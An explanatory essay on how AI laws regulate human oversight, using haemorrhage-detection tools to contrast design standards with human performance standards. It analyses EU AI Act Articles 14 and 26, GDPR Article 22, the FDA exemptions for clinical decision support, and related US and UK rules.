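# Design standards and human performance standards in AI regulation

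## Rules for the system and rules for the person who oversees it

Lawmakers who want people to oversee AI systems can write two kinds of rule. A *design standard* requires the system to have certain features or to make certain human actions possible. A *human performance standard* requires the person overseeing the system to achieve something, such as noticing and correcting its errors. (It does not mean that an AI must perform as well as a human.) The choice matters because a human performance standard may require more vigilance, speed or independence of judgement than people can sustain.

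Such rules can bind three parties. The *provider* develops an AI system and places it on the market. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, and the *overseer* is the person the deployer assigns to monitor it and intervene when it errs.

### One missed haemorrhage, five rules

Hospitals increasingly use AI tools to look for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Radiologists use them to help read the scans, and some hospitals also use them to move urgent scans up the queue, as *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) describes. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) reports how many bleeds three of these tools missed after at least 15 months of routine use: one missed 15 of 580 positive scans, another 11 of 238, and the third 19 of 283.

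A miss by the tool can harm a patient in two ways. The scan may sit in the queue behind less urgent ones, or the radiologist may see no mark and look less carefully than they would have without the tool. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical decision software, calls this habit of taking a missing alert as reassurance "AI Omission Trust".

Here the provider is the software company, the deployer is the hospital and the overseer is the radiologist. A lawmaker who wants fewer missed bleeds could write any of the following rules. The numbers are only examples.

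| Type of rule | Wording | Who must comply | When a regulator can check | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required feature | The tool must withhold its result until the radiologist has entered a finding of their own. | Provider | Before sale, by inspecting the software, and after each update | The tool shows its result early, even if nobody misses a bleed |
| Design performance standard | The tool must allow a radiologist who disagrees with it to overrule the result and alert the ward within one minute. | Provider | Before sale, in a trial with radiologists | Radiologists in the trial cannot do it in time |
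| Competence requirement | The hospital must assign radiologists who know which bleeds the tool tends to miss, with authority to overrule it and at least five minutes per scan. | Deployer | At any time, from training records and rosters | An untrained or overloaded radiologist is on duty, whatever the scans show |
| Human performance standard | The radiologist must find every haemorrhage that the tool misses. | Overseer | After a miss comes to light, or through planted test scans | A bleed gets past both the tool and the radiologist |
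| Joint performance standard | Radiologist and tool together must find at least 98 of every 100 haemorrhages in a test under ordinary working conditions. | Provider, deployer or both, as the law chooses | Before use, and again at intervals | The pair scores below 98; one missed bleed is no breach |

The required feature is the easiest of these to check, since an inspector can open the software and look. It is also the easiest to satisfy without real oversight, because the provider still complies if a hurried radiologist types "no bleed" after a glance. The one-minute rule comes closer to oversight, because a trial shows that real radiologists can overrule the tool. But the minute starts only after a radiologist disagrees with the tool, so the rule does not test whether radiologists ever do.

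A competence requirement covers the skill, training, authority and time an overseer must have. A hospital can prove compliance from its files, and a regulator can act before any patient is harmed. The requirement does not cover what a radiologist then does with the time.

A breach of the human performance standard comes to light later, when a colleague rereads the scan or the patient gets worse, because on an ordinary night nobody knows which scans the tool has got wrong. A hospital can check sooner by using *seeded errors*, known errors that it inserts into real or simulated work to measure whether the overseer catches them. Here it would add scans with known bleeds and no AI mark to the work list and count how many of the bleeds the radiologist reports.

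Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, distinguish loosely specified standards from tightly specified ones. A regulator can set a loose standard by requiring a railway to stop trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard, or a tight one by requiring it to keep them at least three feet from the track. "Take reasonable care to find what the tool misses" is a loose standard, and a court will decide afterwards what care was reasonable. "Find every haemorrhage" is a tight standard, and probably no one meets it. Of the 197 scans showing bleeding after stroke treatment in *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* (2026), the AI missed 8 and the routine radiology reports missed 16.

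A regulator cannot work out the joint result from figures like these, because it depends on which bleeds both the resident and the AI miss. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (2026), residents (doctors training in radiology) missed 12 haemorrhages, and the AI had flagged six of them, so on paper the pair misses only six. That total assumes that residents act on every correct flag and never drop a correct finding because the AI disagrees. But the AI also raised 101 false alarms, and a resident who has dismissed dozens of those may dismiss a true one as well. Measuring the joint result therefore requires testing residents and the AI working together.

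### Means and ends, narrow and broad targets

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, devised a general scheme for classifying rules, which the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) adapts for dangerous industries. The scheme classifies rules in two ways. A rule can require an action (a means) or a result (an end), and it can target one link in the chain that leads to harm (narrow, or "micro") or the harm itself (broad, or "macro").

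An order to install a particular type of valve prescribes a narrow means, while an order to show that everyone can leave a building within a set time prescribes a narrow end. An order for a firm to set up and run a safety management programme prescribes a broad means, which lawyers often call management-based regulation. A duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards prescribes a broad end and is usually enforced through penalties and liability after something has gone wrong.

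The required feature in the haemorrhage case is a narrow means, like the valve. The one-minute rule is a narrow end, most similar to the evacuation test. A building can pass that test because people are able to get out, even though they may stay at their desks when a real alarm rings. The competence requirement is also a narrow means, but it applies to the hospital. The National Academies include a worker training programme among their examples of a means. The requirement would become a broad means if the law required the hospital to study how its oversight might fail and to plan against it.

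The human performance standard requires a result. The target is narrow if the radiologist must catch the tool's misses, and broad if the law imposes a general duty not to harm patients, with liability for breaching it. The joint performance standard also requires a result, but its target is broader than those of the other four wordings. It resembles the US fuel economy rules, which set an average for a carmaker's whole fleet and let the maker decide how to adjust weight, engines or aerodynamics. A hospital that must reach 98 in 100 can buy a better tool, hire more radiologists or change how the two work together.

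Neither distinction settles who has to comply, which is the more important question for oversight. The usual argument for setting goals rather than methods is that the regulated firm knows its own business and can choose the cheapest way to meet the goal. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) sets out that argument at length. It is persuasive for a carmaker but much weaker for a radiologist. A human performance standard can make the radiologist responsible for a result when others control most of the means of achieving it, since the hospital sets the workload and the provider designs the screen.

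Montgomery and colleagues also say that any performance standard needs a requirement in words, a criterion (normally a number) and a test. Rules about overseers tend to include only the requirement. For example, "Remain alert to errors" has no criterion or test, so nobody can tell in advance whether a given radiologist complies.

Numerical standards can also cause problems when they measure only one outcome. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, an essay by Coglianese, recalls that US regulators once tested medicine containers only for resistance to children. Manufacturers passed the test with caps that adults could not get off either, and some adults left the bottles open. A joint performance standard that counted only missed bleeds would invite a similar problem, because a tool could meet it by flagging nearly every scan. In the stroke study, the AI already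 raised a false alarm on 46 of 298 scans without bleeding, compared with 11 for the radiology reports. The standard would also need to measure false alarms.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, accept performance tests for narrow products, such as AI-assisted brakes in a car, but expect difficulty with general-purpose models, whose uses are too varied for one test. Setting a standard for the overseer is difficult for the same reason. It is fairly easy to say what a radiologist should catch when overseeing a haemorrhage tool, which has one task, but much harder to say what an office worker should catch when a chatbot drafts both contracts and code.

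### Seeing in the dark

The boundaries between the five types are also blurred, as a US court noticed long before AI laws existed. In 1981 a Chevrolet Blazer left the road and hit a tree, leaving Patricia Wood, a passenger, quadriplegic. She sued General Motors, arguing that a vehicle without air bags was defective. The federal safety standard allowed the company to install seat belts and a warning system instead, so it argued that federal law blocked her claim. Wood replied that her claim could not conflict with the federal standard, because federal regulators had power to set only performance standards, whereas a lawsuit like hers creates a design standard.

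In *Wood v. General Motors Corp* (1988), the First Circuit rejected that reply and held, over a dissent, that federal law blocked the claim. The judges agreed that the two kinds of standard differ in theory, but wrote that "in practice the line is not so clear". They observed that a rule that drivers must be able to see in the dark is not very different from a rule that vehicles must have lights. The federal standard was itself a hybrid, because it was nominally about protecting occupants in a crash but named seat belts.

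Montgomery and colleagues find the remark slightly unimaginative, since infrared equipment might one day let a driver see in the dark more cheaply than lights do. Their objection is fair, and it shows that the closeness depends on the technology available. As Coglianese (2019) explains more generally in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, if there is currently only one way to achieve a required result, a rule requiring that result leaves no more freedom than an order to use that method.

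Oversight rules blur in the same way. Suppose the law requires that a radiologist be able to tell which parts of a scan the tool failed to analyse. If a shaded overlay is the only known method, the law in effect requires a shaded overlay. A competence requirement can also become a human performance standard. A rule that radiologists must have "enough time to read each scan properly" is about rosters, but if a regulator has to define "properly", the natural definition is a rate of bleeds found. Lawmakers may therefore regulate the radiologist's performance when they meant to regulate only working conditions.

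### What automation does to the overseer

Whether a person can meet a human performance standard is a question for psychology, and three concepts come up repeatedly.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, and an experiment summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) found it even in very experienced radiologists. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) explains that it leads to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, a radiologist who overlooks a bleed because the tool didn't mark it makes an omission error.

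*Vigilance decrement* is the decline over time in a person's detection of rare signals. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites Mackworth's experiments to support the claim that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The errors of a good AI tool are rare signals. The three haemorrhage tools, for example, missed a bleed about once in every 80, 103 and 56 scans, respectively.

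*Situation awareness* is a person's ongoing understanding of what a process is doing and what it will probably do next. People lose it when a machine does the work and they stop keeping track. Bainbridge described this effect without using the term. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must take over from an automatic system in a hurry has no time to do this.

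Much of the case against relying on human overseers comes from a short paper on industrial control rooms by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She argued that designers see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can, leaving the operator to watch the machine and do the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. But skills fade without use, and the operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge also called monitoring the machine "an impossible task", because the firm installed the computer to do the job better than the operator who must now check its work.

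Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to the radiologist. The operator Bainbridge describes watches a steady process, while a radiologist reads a new image each time and can compare the tool's verdict with the scan. An overseer who checks a credit score built from hundreds of variables has no such independent evidence, so the argument applies almost fully there. To reduce the problem, Bainbridge recommended alarms, practice on simulators and short spells of manual control. She warned against artificially raising the machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. That is a reason to use seeded errors sparingly.

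Another objection comes from within her own tradition. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises engineers for treating the variability of human behaviour as a liability, when few of their training schemes, procedures or automatic systems would work without people who adapt. If that is right, it counts against a rule that specifies everything the overseer must do, since adaptability is much of the reason for having one. But the objection does not show that people can adapt to an error they have not noticed.

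### Two ways to fail

A human performance standard works only if people can meet it. If radiologists cannot reliably find what an AI tool misses, requiring them to do so will assign blame for the missed findings without protecting patients.

A provider can meet a design standard even when nobody oversees the system. A seat belt, unlike an air bag, protects only a passenger who fastens it. The Blazer complied with federal law, but its seat belt did nothing for Wood, who was not wearing it. An AI system can likewise have every control that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, and *Beyond Automation* (2026) warns that even putting a person in front of those controls does not amount to effective oversight.

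Coglianese and Crum propose regulating AI with flexible "leashes", which work only while a human oversees the system. In their first example of harm, that oversight failed. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it killed her, and the person assigned to monitor the system was allegedly watching television on a phone.

There are three responses to this. The first is to regulate the design, on the view that a provider can change a machine more reliably than a law can change human attention. The second is to place duties on overseers and their employers, because only they control who watches, with what training, and for how long. The third is to require a test showing that the overseer and the system together catch the errors that matter before anyone may rely on the overseer.

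## What current AI laws require of systems and of overseers

Of these three responses, the EU AI Act relies mainly on the first. It obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to build systems that people can oversee, and it obliges deployers to assign suitable people to oversee them. It does not expressly require anyone to test how well person and system perform together, and it places no duty on the overseer as such. (A radiologist in sole practice would owe the deployer's duties, but only because she is also the deployer.)

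The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two annexes under which a system can be high-risk. Annex I covers products and their safety components if EU product law requires an outside body to assess them before sale. As a medical device, the haemorrhage tool would normally fall under this annex. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring, policing and border control.

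Neither group has to comply yet. The Act set August 2026 as the date for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. In the preamble, the legislators blame the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, which covers quality management.

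Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU's amendment to the Act only gave it more time. Her main objection is that the Act regulates too much. Whether or not she is right about that, her complaint about the amendment is nearly right on human oversight. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14 or Article 26(2), and the only clause about overseers it rewrote was Article 4, on AI literacy.

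Some systems may remain exempt from the oversight rules even after 2028. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the rules cover a system that was on the market before the cut-off date only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old haemorrhage tool without Article 14 applying to it, as long as the provider doesn't significantly change the tool's design. The amending regulation also allows the Commission to limit some AI Act requirements where product law already protects people equally well, so medical-device rules could eventually replace parts of Article 14 for such tools.

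### Article 14, clause by clause

The table sorts the main oversight clauses by the types of rule in the haemorrhage example. The wording comes from the European Commission's *Article 14* and *Article 26* pages, and from Article 4 as amended.

| Clause | Requirement | Who must comply | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Provider | Design performance standard |
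| 14(3)(a) | The system has built-in oversight measures, where technically feasible | Provider | Required feature, which the provider chooses |
| 14(3)(b) | The provider identifies oversight measures for the deployer to carry out | Provider, then deployer | Required action |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's limits and watch for anomalies | Provider | Design performance standard |
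| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Provider | Design performance standard in form, with no obvious test |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Provider | Design performance standard |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output | Provider | Design performance standard |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene, or stop the system safely | Provider | Close to a required feature |
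| 14(5) | Two competent people separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it | Provider, through measures that bind the deployer | Required procedure plus competence requirement |
| 26(2) | Overseers have competence, training, authority and support | Deployer | Competence requirement |
| 4 | Staff receive help in developing AI literacy | Provider and deployer | Weak competence requirement |

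Paragraph 1 sets the general rule that a provider must design the system, including its human-machine interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it. This is a very loose design performance standard, with no criterion or test.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Nobody can breach a statement of purpose, but it still matters for interpretation because oversight that exists only on paper does not reduce those risks.

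Under paragraph 3, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a haemorrhage tool could program it to withhold its result until the radiologist has entered a finding. It could also leave the software as it is and write in the manual that radiologists should read the scan first. Paragraph 3 allows either, as long as the measures match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The manual instruction is much cheaper, but it will probably be far less effective on a busy night.

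Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The ability to stop the system is the simplest to inspect, because the Act itself suggests a stop button or something similar. The ability to override it is nearly as simple. An inspector can confirm that the radiologist is able to reject the tool's verdict, though not that the hospital's managers will put up with a radiologist who does so often. A provider can also test whether radiologists interpret the output correctly, for instance by asking them what an unmarked scan means. (It means that the tool found nothing, which is different from there being nothing to find.)

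The duty on understanding and monitoring requires the provider only to enable "detecting and addressing anomalies", whereas a human performance standard would require the radiologist to do it. If a radiologist understands the tool's weaknesses and has every opportunity to notice a miss but doesn't, nobody has breached this clause.

The duty to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias is unusual among the AI Act's requirements. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found no explanation in the legislative history for why the Act names only this one. An earlier opinion of the European Parliament had called for safety by design and appropriate training to *overcome* the bias. The final text requires only awareness of it, which may not reduce it.

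### Two people for one match

Paragraph 5 is stricter but applies only to remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people by comparing their faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The provider's measures must "ensure" that the deployer does not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

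This clause comes closer than any other in Article 14 to regulating what overseers do, because the two people must carry out a check. They do not have to reach the right answer, so the deployer has still followed the procedure if both confirm a false match.

How much the second person adds depends on how independent the two are. Suppose each would wrongly confirm one false match in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one in a hundred, but the figure stays at one in ten if the same resemblance fools both every time. The word "separately" presumably means that one person can't just countersign the other's form, but both still start from the same machine's suggestion.

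The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because a false match in those settings can end in an arrest or a refusal of entry. Article 26(10) still bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the output of a system that identifies people after the event, for example from recorded footage.

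The definition of remote identification excludes other cases from paragraph 5. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of an automated border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport chip. This is verification, so paragraph 5 does not apply. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, it is performing remote identification, although the traveller may notice no difference.

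### What deployers must provide

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, has the same wording. The clause leaves "necessary" undefined because it does not specify what the overseer should be competent to achieve.

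The list does not include time. A hospital that gives a well-trained radiologist thirty seconds per scan has arguably denied her the necessary support, but a regulator would have to make that case, because the Act sets no minimum time and does not mention workload. The hospital could cite Article 26(3), under which the deployer's duties do not affect its freedom to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures. It could plausibly use that freedom to defend a roster that leaves little time per scan, though not to assign someone incompetent, because the duty in Article 26(2) still applies.

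Two other duties in Article 26 also matter for oversight. Deployers must monitor how the system operates, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If the logs show when the tool displayed its result and when the radiologist signed off, they provide some evidence of whether the radiologist checked the result.

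Article 4 applies to AI systems in general, including those that are not high-risk. The 2024 wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure "to their best extent" that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The amended version requires them to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), which welcomes the change, explains that organisations do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level.

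The old duty was weak, but it specified a result, so a regulator could question staff to find out whether they knew enough. Under the new wording, an organisation that runs a reasonable course has a good defence even if the staff learned little from it. Legislators made the change because they concluded that a strict duty did not suit every type of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

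Article 26(2) limits the damage that weakening Article 4's literacy duty does to the oversight of high-risk systems, because it separately requires trained overseers. But Article 4 has applied since February 2025, while Article 26(2) will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the weakened literacy duty is the only one of these clauses in effect.

### Must oversight be possible, or must it work?

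Suppose a provider supplies a clear interface, an override button and a warning about automation bias, but the hospital's radiologists still accept the tool's output almost every time, including when it is wrong. Has the provider complied with Article 14?

There is a reasonable textual argument that Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a design standard for systems rather than a performance standard for the people overseeing them. Paragraph 1 requires that people "can" oversee the system effectively, and paragraph 4 requires that the system enable them to. When the legislators wanted to secure an outcome, as with the two-person check, they wrote "ensure". The Act also grew out of product-safety law, which regulates what a manufacturer puts on the market and holds it responsible for little of what users do with the product.

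Laux and Ruschemeier reject this argument. They argue that Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard, so a provider that never assesses whether its warnings raise anyone's awareness has made the requirement meaningless. They also suggest that the occurrence of automation bias could be evidence that the provider failed in its duty.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, takes a position between the two. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, reads Article 14 as a capability standard, under which a human must be able to override the system and not merely be present. Bauer argues, however, that a regulator can observe that the deployer assigned and trained someone but not whether that person can override the system, and that the paperwork is a poor guide to this ability.

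A provider would want to know which reading a court will adopt, and the text seems to favour one close to Bauer's.

The word "effectively" describes what must be possible. If ordinary trained radiologists, working at an ordinary pace, regularly miss the tool's errors, then people cannot effectively oversee it, however good the override button is. If they notice the errors in a realistic trial, the provider has met the standard, and one radiologist's lapse does not put it in breach. This reading gives meaning to both "can" and "effectively", and it makes a trial with real users the natural way to prove compliance.

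The Act does not prescribe such a trial or set a pass mark. The harmonised standards on oversight may fill the gap, and the European Commission has promised separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. Neither would bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final word on what the Act means.

A provider that breaches Article 14 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On the stricter reading, though, a regulator would first have to prove that automation bias occurred, and Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that it could do so easily. One wrong decision is little evidence of bias, since a radiologist can miss a bleed for many reasons. Psychologists establish bias through experiments that cover many decisions, but re-enacting a hospital's oversight this way would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators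 to rely instead on expert witnesses, who would review the working conditions, the information that overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions.

Some decisions also lack a right answer to compare with. A later scan will often settle whether a patient had a bleed, but Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a harder example from research on hiring. A provider states that its recruitment tool selects candidates from minority groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The tool then picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%, though with groups this small, one more woman would have raised it to 100%. The overseer has evidence of unfairness by the provider's own measure, but may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. If she approves the list, nobody can easily tell whether she deferred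 to the tool or used her own judgement.

### The provider has the duty, the deployer controls many of the causes

Even if a regulator could prove automation bias, the provider might not be the right party to punish. Laux and Ruschemeier list the factors that psychologists associate with the bias: tiredness, conscientiousness, accountability for the outcome, training, screen design, how the screen presents information, workload, task complexity, and the social and physical surroundings. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls or influences most of the other factors. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only in Article 14, which addresses providers.

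If the hospital cut the time for each scan from five minutes to two, its radiologists might start to rely on the tool and miss bleeds they used to find, even though the provider had changed nothing. The provider may have to answer for the hospital's scheduling decision if the occurrence of automation bias is evidence against it. If the provider only has to make oversight possible, it has a good defence, and the question becomes whether anything in the Act applies to the hospital's decision.

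Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act should be read together with Article 14, so that the "necessary" training and support includes whatever overseers need to remain aware of automation bias. Deployers would then owe a duty to the extent that they control the causes of that bias. This reading is sensible, and Laux and Ruschemeier claim only that it is possible and plausible. But awareness does not reduce an overseer's workload, and a radiologist with two minutes per scan may know all about automation bias and still lack the time to counteract it. To extend the duty to work schedules, a court would have to hold that "support" includes time, despite the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources.

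The duty could also distort design, because a provider that fears liability for over-reliance has an incentive to make overseers distrust its product, for example by attaching a warning to every result that it may be wrong. Overseers might then reject correct results, harming the deployer and the people whose cases it decides. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have accepted this because they considered a human mistake more tolerable than a transfer of power to a machine. Such a mistake could still harm a patient, for example if a radiologist dismissed a bleed that the tool had found.

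### How human review can take a system out of strict regulation

The provisions discussed so far add human oversight to risky systems. Other provisions regulate a system less because a human reviews its output. The quality of that review then matters more, since fewer other safeguards remain.

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk of harm. The provider must show that the system does one of four things: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, or performs a preparatory task. A system of the third kind must not be meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment "without proper human review". The Act gives the example of software that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. A system that profiles people,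 meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them, is never exempt.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in this exemption. A reviewer may defer to a system that is only meant to support her, but an exempt system no longer counts as high-risk, so the duty to enable awareness of that tendency does not apply to it. Providers also judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, and no authority has to approve the exemption in advance. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to check their systems against the automation-bias clause before claiming the exemption.

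The Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, close part of this gap. The Commission states that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system's purpose falls under Annex III, and that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class just by requiring human involvement. Involvement counts only as evidence of what task the system performs. A system that recommends whether to grant a particular person a benefit is not doing a preparatory task, even if an official is free to reject the recommendation. Bauer's reading, that the outcome under the draft depends on whether the person can overturn the output, is therefore too generous to providers.

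The Commission also defines "proper" review as meaningful and comprehensive, and says the reviewer should consider the material behind the original assessment together with the system's result. The system must explain the discrepancies it flags. In the Commission's example, software compares completed eligibility checks with past practice, and an official decides whether any discrepancy matters.

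The exemption depends on what the provider intends the system to do. The provider documents its reasoning and registers the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can later reclassify the system, and they can impose penalties if the provider misclassified it to avoid the rules. But once a system is exempt, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies, so nobody has to train the official who carries out the proper review or give her time for it. The guidelines are a non-binding draft.

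Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises. An organisation can avoid the article by having a person make the final decision, which gives it an incentive to employ someone to approve the system's outputs without reviewing them.

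In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the Court of Justice made that harder. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay loans, and a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if a person has real power to decide otherwise, and even if the provider and deployer have met every oversight duty in the AI Act.

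The test in *SCHUFA* therefore depends on the role the score actually plays in the decision, rather than on the person's authority. This is a better test than whether a human was present, but the evidence will often be ambiguous. A loan officer who follows the score in 98 of 100 cases may be accepting it without review, or may have checked every case and found that the score was usually right. Only the cases in which the score is wrong would distinguish the two, and the bank seldom knows which cases those are.

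US medical-device law has a similar exemption. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives recommendations to clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. For this condition, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance revised in January 2026, that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, the data behind it, its performance in clinical validation and its known limits. Software for urgent decisions generally cannot meet this condition, because the clinician has no time for a review.

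The 2026 revision relaxed the rules for software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A single recommendation is easier to accept without thought than a list, which gives a clinician some reason to compare options. The independent-review condition is therefore more important than it was before.

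The FDA's condition is a design performance standard, so the software stays exempt even if no clinician opens the explanation. The haemorrhage tool does not qualify for the exemption because another of the four conditions excludes software that analyses medical images. US law therefore treats it as a device, regardless of how carefully the radiologist reads the scan.

### Clauses elsewhere

Clauses requiring some form of human oversight are common. In 2022, Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies with such clauses for government algorithms. Three recent examples from outside the EU show how differently lawmakers can word these clauses.

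The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of GDPR Article 22, and the new provisions have been in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act gives no further definition, but ministers can make regulations that specify which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. Until they do, employers have no statutory rule on, for example, how many minutes a manager must spend on each rejected job application.

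California's privacy regulator has more specific rules on automated decision-making, which took effect in January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules do not apply to a business if a human is involved. To count as involved, the person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

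Knowledge and authority are competence requirements, much like those in Article 26(2). The duty to review and analyse goes further because it concerns what the person does in each case, but it does not set a human performance standard. A manager who studies the output, weighs the other evidence and reaches the wrong conclusion still counts as involved. If the manager does not meet these requirements, the business has to follow the rules on notice, access and opting out, but the manager faces no penalty.

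US military policy on autonomous weapons is written almost entirely as a design standard. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, and what is "appropriate" can vary with the weapon and the circumstances. Its firmer requirements include realistic testing of the weapon and an interface that trained operators can readily understand, but none sets a level of accuracy for the operator's judgement.

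International law has no equivalent rule yet. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, but they did not decide whether those rules will be binding (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, November 2026).

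## The case for regulating the design

Suppose 4,000 radiologists in 200 hospitals use the same AI tool to detect haemorrhages, and its screen design leads some of them to assume that an unmarked scan is clean. Hospitals would have to train each radiologist to avoid this mistake, repeat the training as its effects fade, and train every new recruit. The provider can change the screen once for everyone, and a regulator can inspect the new design before it is used with patients.

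Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have long argued along these lines. Donald Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988) blames bad design for most of what people call human error. The psychologist James Reason wrote in 2000 that we cannot change human nature but can change the conditions in which people work. (His conditions include management and staffing, so he is only partly an ally here.)

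In law, Howard Latin argued in 1994 that courts should not let manufacturers substitute warnings for safer designs, because people misread warnings, forget them or never see them. Similarly, under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of US product liability law, a warning that leaves much of a danger in place is not enough if the manufacturer can reasonably design the danger out of the product. Neither was about AI, but the argument easily applies to a provider that tells overseers to beware of automation bias, since that is also a warning.

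### Removing a hazard comes before warning about it

Safety engineers rank protective measures by how well they expect them to work. In workplace safety, the order is to eliminate the hazard, substitute something less dangerous, add engineering controls such as machine guards, change procedures and training, and, last, hand out protective equipment. *Hierarchy of Controls*, a page by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, adds that removing a hazard can be simple and inexpensive while a process is still being designed, but may require major changes once it is running. That favours rules that bind the provider before sale.

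EU medical-device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires a similar order. Manufacturers must first reduce risks through safe design, then add protection such as alarms, and then provide safety information and, where appropriate, training. Article 9 of the AI Act sets much the same order for high-risk AI systems.

The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) has an example that shows why the order makes sense. A user setting up a dialysis machine swaps the containers of fresh and used fluid because they look alike and have identical connectors. The manufacturer could make the labels more distinctive, but would then have to test whether people notice them. It could instead fit different connectors, so that the wrong container does not attach. Changing the connectors is the only design change in the FDA's sample analyses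 that needs no new test with users.

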